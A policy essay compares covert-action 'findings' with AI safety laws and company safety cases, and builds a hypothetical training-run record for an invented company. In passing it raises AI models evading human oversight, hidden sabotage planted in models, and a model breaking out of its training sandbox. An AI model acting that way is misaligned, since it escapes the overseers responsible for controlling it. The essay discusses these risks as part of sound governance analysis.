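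California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, and was in force when a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking it the following February. The law (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies in full to companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

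A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore relax a rule, release a model, see how the release goes, and only then explain the change. The 1991 Act closed a similar gap by forbidding retroactive findings.

New York's law has much of the same wording and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). It gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version lowered the fines and left out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts. California's legislators also dropped audits from SB 53. An analysis for the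 California State Assembly describes a version with yearly audits from 2030, which are not in the enacted law.

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted documents, but the company may forbid notes and copies and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. Members of Congress complained of similar restrictions at their briefings. The auditor still produces a signed report, which must explain any material deviation from the law's requirements and the reason for it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits check companies against their own standards, so a company with an undemanding framework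 could pass easily.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closest to requiring a finding. Companies can voluntarily sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For its riskiest models, a company that signs must tell the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, what would invalidate that reasoning, and how it decided to go ahead. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will check at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating.

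These rules mostly apply when a company releases a model, but companies make some of the most important decisions before then. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*, relaying an Axios report, describes unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that are said to be far more capable than the public ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California and the EU, covers models used only inside the company in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

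### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that a company should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that the training is acceptably safe. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star".

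*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review procedure in OpenAI's training safety guidelines. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissent looking for flaws in it, and the training team has to answer. Senior research and safety leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the training run. If a new problem might undermine the safety case, staff have to start a plan for pausing every affected run. President Ford's 1976 order on covert action also required dissents, but it gave nobody a veto over the President.

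The table compares these documents with a finding.

| | Covert action finding | California, New York and Illinois | EU code of practice | OpenAI's safety case guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The President | No executive has to sign the framework; in Illinois, the lead auditor signs the audit | The company is responsible; for OpenAI, its Irish subsidiary | Senior leaders review the case, and each has a veto |
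| What it states | Objectives, agencies involved, any significant use of third parties | How the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk; test results | Why the risks are acceptable and how the company decided | Why the training is safe enough |
| When | Before the operation | At or before release | At or before release | Before a training run starts or continues |
| Who receives it | The intelligence committees, or eight leaders | The public, with redactions; state offices receive internal-use summaries | The EU's AI Office | Company leaders, internal oversight bodies, auditors |
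| Changes | Written notice of significant changes | New text and justification within 30 days | Updates when a model's abilities or risks change | A plan to pause if a new problem undermines the case |
| How long it is kept | No fixed period | Five years for redacted material; in Illinois, audit reports for as long as the model is deployed plus five years | At least ten years | Tamper-proof logs of what AI agents did |
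| Penalty | No spending without a finding | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in Illinois | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | Leaders answer for it in performance reviews |

The table lists only documents, so it leaves out embedded evaluators, who might fill the biggest gap in the covert action system. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). An evaluator with a company laptop could read a safety case and then look at the test logs behind it, whereas the intelligence committees have usually had to ask the CIA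 for that kind of material.

The pledge described in the Los Angeles Times is voluntary and offers only access, not the power to stop a training run. OpenAI's safety cases have moved further into practice. On November 18 the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced them and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. It added that these judgments "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders cannot tell which ones the group will see.

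### A hypothetical record for one training run

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A company could make that argument perfectly without explaining why the world needs the system, which a finding would also have to do. Anthropic tried to explain why in a 2023 essay on its purpose, but it set no date by which anyone could tell whether its explanation was right.

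The following record is hypothetical. Its format is extrapolated from the covert action files and the studies of written plans, not taken from any law or company.

Quillon is an invented company that tells the public it builds powerful AI to make AI safe. On March 1, 2027, its chief executive signs a record authorizing the training of Q5, a model more capable than anything on the market. The run will cost $800 million and start on March 15. Her stated reason is that a safety-focused company must stay at the frontier, and the record breaks this into premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

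| Premise | Evidence on March 1, 2027 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Some safety research needs a model as capable as Q5 | A method for catching hidden sabotage found 31 of 100 planted cases in the older Q3 and 64 of 100 in Q4 | By December 1, 2027, Quillon has fewer than two safety results that it cannot reproduce on Q4 |
| Rivals will soon have such a model anyway | Two rivals have announced training runs of similar size | No rival has released a comparable model by December 1, 2027 |
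| Rivals copy the safety practices of leading companies | One rival adopted Quillon's monitoring system five months after Q4 came out | No rival has adopted a practice first used on Q5 by March 1, 2028 |
| Quillon can contain Q5 during training | Testers tried 400 times to break out of the sandbox and failed | Q5 reaches the open internet during training |

Only the last premise belongs in a safety case. The other three are reasons for taking the risk at all.

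An employee from another team writes the dissent. He thinks two results in nine months is too low a threshold. He also points out that the draft leaves out the $3 billion that the budget expects Q5 to earn in its first year. The chief executive keeps the threshold but adds the $3 billion figure. The CIA's lawyer similarly got the hostages mentioned in the January 1986 finding on Iran by objecting that a draft had left them out.

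Quillon's record should include the money because a company can have a commercial motive and a sincere safety motive at the same time. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of the industry's safety views are "very genuinely held", and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Readers should know about both motives, since either would be enough to explain the decision to train.

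If either of the record's first two premises fails, Quillon may not start a larger run until the chief executive has signed a new record that addresses the failure and an outside evaluator has replied to the new record in writing.

Quillon's board and its embedded evaluators receive the full text, including the dissent. The state regulator receives everything except details that would help someone break the sandbox. A third party holds a sealed copy, and the public gets the premises and the deadlines. Very little of this would help a competitor.

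### A disappointing December

On December 1, 2027, Quillon's safety team has produced one result, which a researcher has since reproduced on Q4. The team got only 5 percent of the computing time on Q5, because paying customers used the rest. Q5 is selling well and has not escaped, and no rival has released a comparable model.

Two premises in the precise record have failed. The second failure is more awkward for Quillon because it suggests that the company pushed the frontier forward more than it kept up with it. The chief executive cannot say that she expected these failures all along, but she can reply that nine months may be too short for research, and that rivals may have finished similar models and held them back for safety reasons. Both explanations could well be true, and the evaluators can check the first by asking why the team got so little computing time.

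She may still have been right to train Q5, since a sensible forecast can turn out wrong. Judging her only by the outcome would encourage her to write more cautious forecasts next time. The record only prevents her from making the same argument for Q6 without acknowledging that her forecast for Q5 was wrong.

Now suppose she had signed one sentence instead: "Training Q5 will keep a safety-focused developer at the frontier, in line with our mission." In December Q5 is the most capable model on the market, so Quillon is at the frontier and the decision looks like a success. If a rival had overtaken it, Quillon could have used the same sentence to justify a bigger run to catch up. Either way, Quillon can justify building Q6 without mentioning the safety team.

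Precise findings also create problems. Researchers who need two results by December may rush out two trivial ones, and the chief executive may learn to choose premises that are almost certain to hold. The dissent is the main protection against that second problem. If nobody with any standing reads it, the findings will become vaguer within a few runs.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues against demanding too much precision early on. He says AI companies' commitments are often vague and thinly justified because they are first attempts that companies need to try, find fault with and revise, and that waiting for rigor could take decades. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually settle the open questions.

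This is a good argument against treating a first framework as a contract, but it does little to justify the vague sentence about Q5. Quillon's deadlines set when it should revise. Quillon can still move a deadline in July if it has learned more about how long the research takes, as long as it explains this in the July version. Changing the deadline on December 2 would be harder to defend.

### Who can stop the run

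The comparison with covert action is weakest on the overseers' power. Congress controls the money for covert action, but an AI company gets its money from investors and customers, many of whom want the next model.

A board could copy the U.S. Code's ban on spending without a finding by refusing to release computing time until someone files a signed record. This would be easy to enforce, because a large training run cannot start unless somebody allocates the chips. OpenAI's guidelines already include a similar rule for alarms, which stops training automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. But a board can waive its own rule, as Presidents could with their directives, and a chief executive may be able to replace a reviewer who keeps using the veto. The CIA's skeptical lawyer lost the general counsel's job shortly before Trump signed the Venezuela finding.

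Outside penalties would be harder to waive, but the American ones are small. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the state's $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller percentage for the leading developers. A fine set as a percentage of the training run's cost would get more attention.

The state laws also encourage companies to promise less, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weaker one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with nothing binding on the internal use of models. It also reports that Amodei disputed parts of Calvin's list of criticisms. Whatever the company's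 motive, its lawyers would have had good reason to recommend a modest document. A law could weaken this incentive by specifying what the record must contain, such as a premise, a date and a result that would count against the premise, and fining companies for omissions but not for forecasts that turn out wrong.

The state rules may not last, either, because SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it. According to thezvi, a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules, some of which he thought good. Lehane (2026) explained in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI also wants mandatory national requirements and will support state legislation until Congress acts. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* objects that the companies whose engineering led to the Hugging Face breach have largely written the response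 to it.

### Fear of the courtroom

Executives who watched Musk's lawyers read out Greg Brockman's private notes have a reason to write less down. Quillon could not invoke the state secrets privilege to keep its papers out of court. If Q5 helped somebody attack a hospital, the victims' lawyers would ask for the dissent first.

The state laws only partly protect records. Illinois, for example, exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditors' notes from public records requests once they reach a state office. A journalist therefore can't get them through such a request, but the exemption isn't written to limit what a court can order a company to hand over in a lawsuit.

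One possible reply is a limited legal privilege. Many US states restrict the use of hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors in malpractice suits, so that doctors will speak frankly. A similar rule for AI companies could cover the dissent and the risk estimates if the company filed them before the run began. It should not cover test results or logs, which victims may need to prove what happened. Even this limited rule would restrict the use of the dissent, which might be the best evidence that executives knew about the danger.

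Companies can also benefit from a dated record. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A company accused of misleading the public could use a record made before an accident to show what it believed and why. The CIA's protective draft of November 1985 was frank for a similar reason. This protection would appeal most to people who think their actions are defensible.

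No form can make employees candid if they expect to suffer for it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in 2026, said that people need to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees and adds that people determined to game rules will always find a way. California lets employees who work on serious safety risks report specific and substantial dangers to the Attorney General and forbids companies from punishing them for it. An employee in such a job whose written dissent was ignored could use this law, but it doesn't cover colleagues in other jobs.

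### Sealed copies and missing records

Trade secrets can justify withholding parts of a record, but not letting the company keep the only copy, as Poindexter did with the finding he tore up. Quillon could give a sealed copy to a court-approved custodian, who would open it after a serious accident, on a regulator's order, or after five years.

Quillon could also prove the date without showing anyone the text. It would run the file through a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters, and publish the string on March 1. Changing even one comma in the file would produce a different string, so anyone who later received the document could check that it was the one Quillon had in March.

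This proves only that the file existed, so a dishonest company could write one record predicting that rivals would catch up by December and another predicting that they would not, publish both strings, and reveal only the record that turned out right. To prevent this, the custodian would have to keep a numbered register with one record for each training run and note any amendments. The custodian would also need to know how many runs there had been, which the embedded evaluators could confirm.

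The penalty for failing to write a required record has to be worse than the embarrassment the record would likely cause, or companies will not write it. American courts can already let a jury assume that evidence a party deliberately destroyed would have hurt that party's case. A statute could extend this rule to training records that a company was required to make and didn't. Victims could then use the absence of a record against the company in court.

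### Overseers the company picks

The President doesn't choose who sits on the intelligence committees, but Quillon would choose its auditor under the Illinois law, and Anthropic appoints the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Illinois bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars the company from tying payment to the results. But an auditor who wants the contract again next year still has a reason to go easy on the company.

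Reviewers can criticize a company anyway. According to thezvi, the research organization METR questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's Risk Reports but agreed that the risk was low. It would be more reassuring to see a reviewer disagree with the conclusion and keep its access.

A regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and collect their fees from the whole industry. California may be moving towards approving auditors. Two bills Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 created a state framework for independent AI auditing, according to AI Central. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own standards body by early 2027. That body could agree on a common format for records like Quillon's, but its members would still be overseeing themselves.

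Shared rules could also change what goes into the record. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a plan that would require every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing agreed levels of capability. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but has not set the exact threshold. If rivals had to stop at the same point, Quillon could no longer write that they would soon have such a model anyway, and would have to justify Q5 on the other premises.
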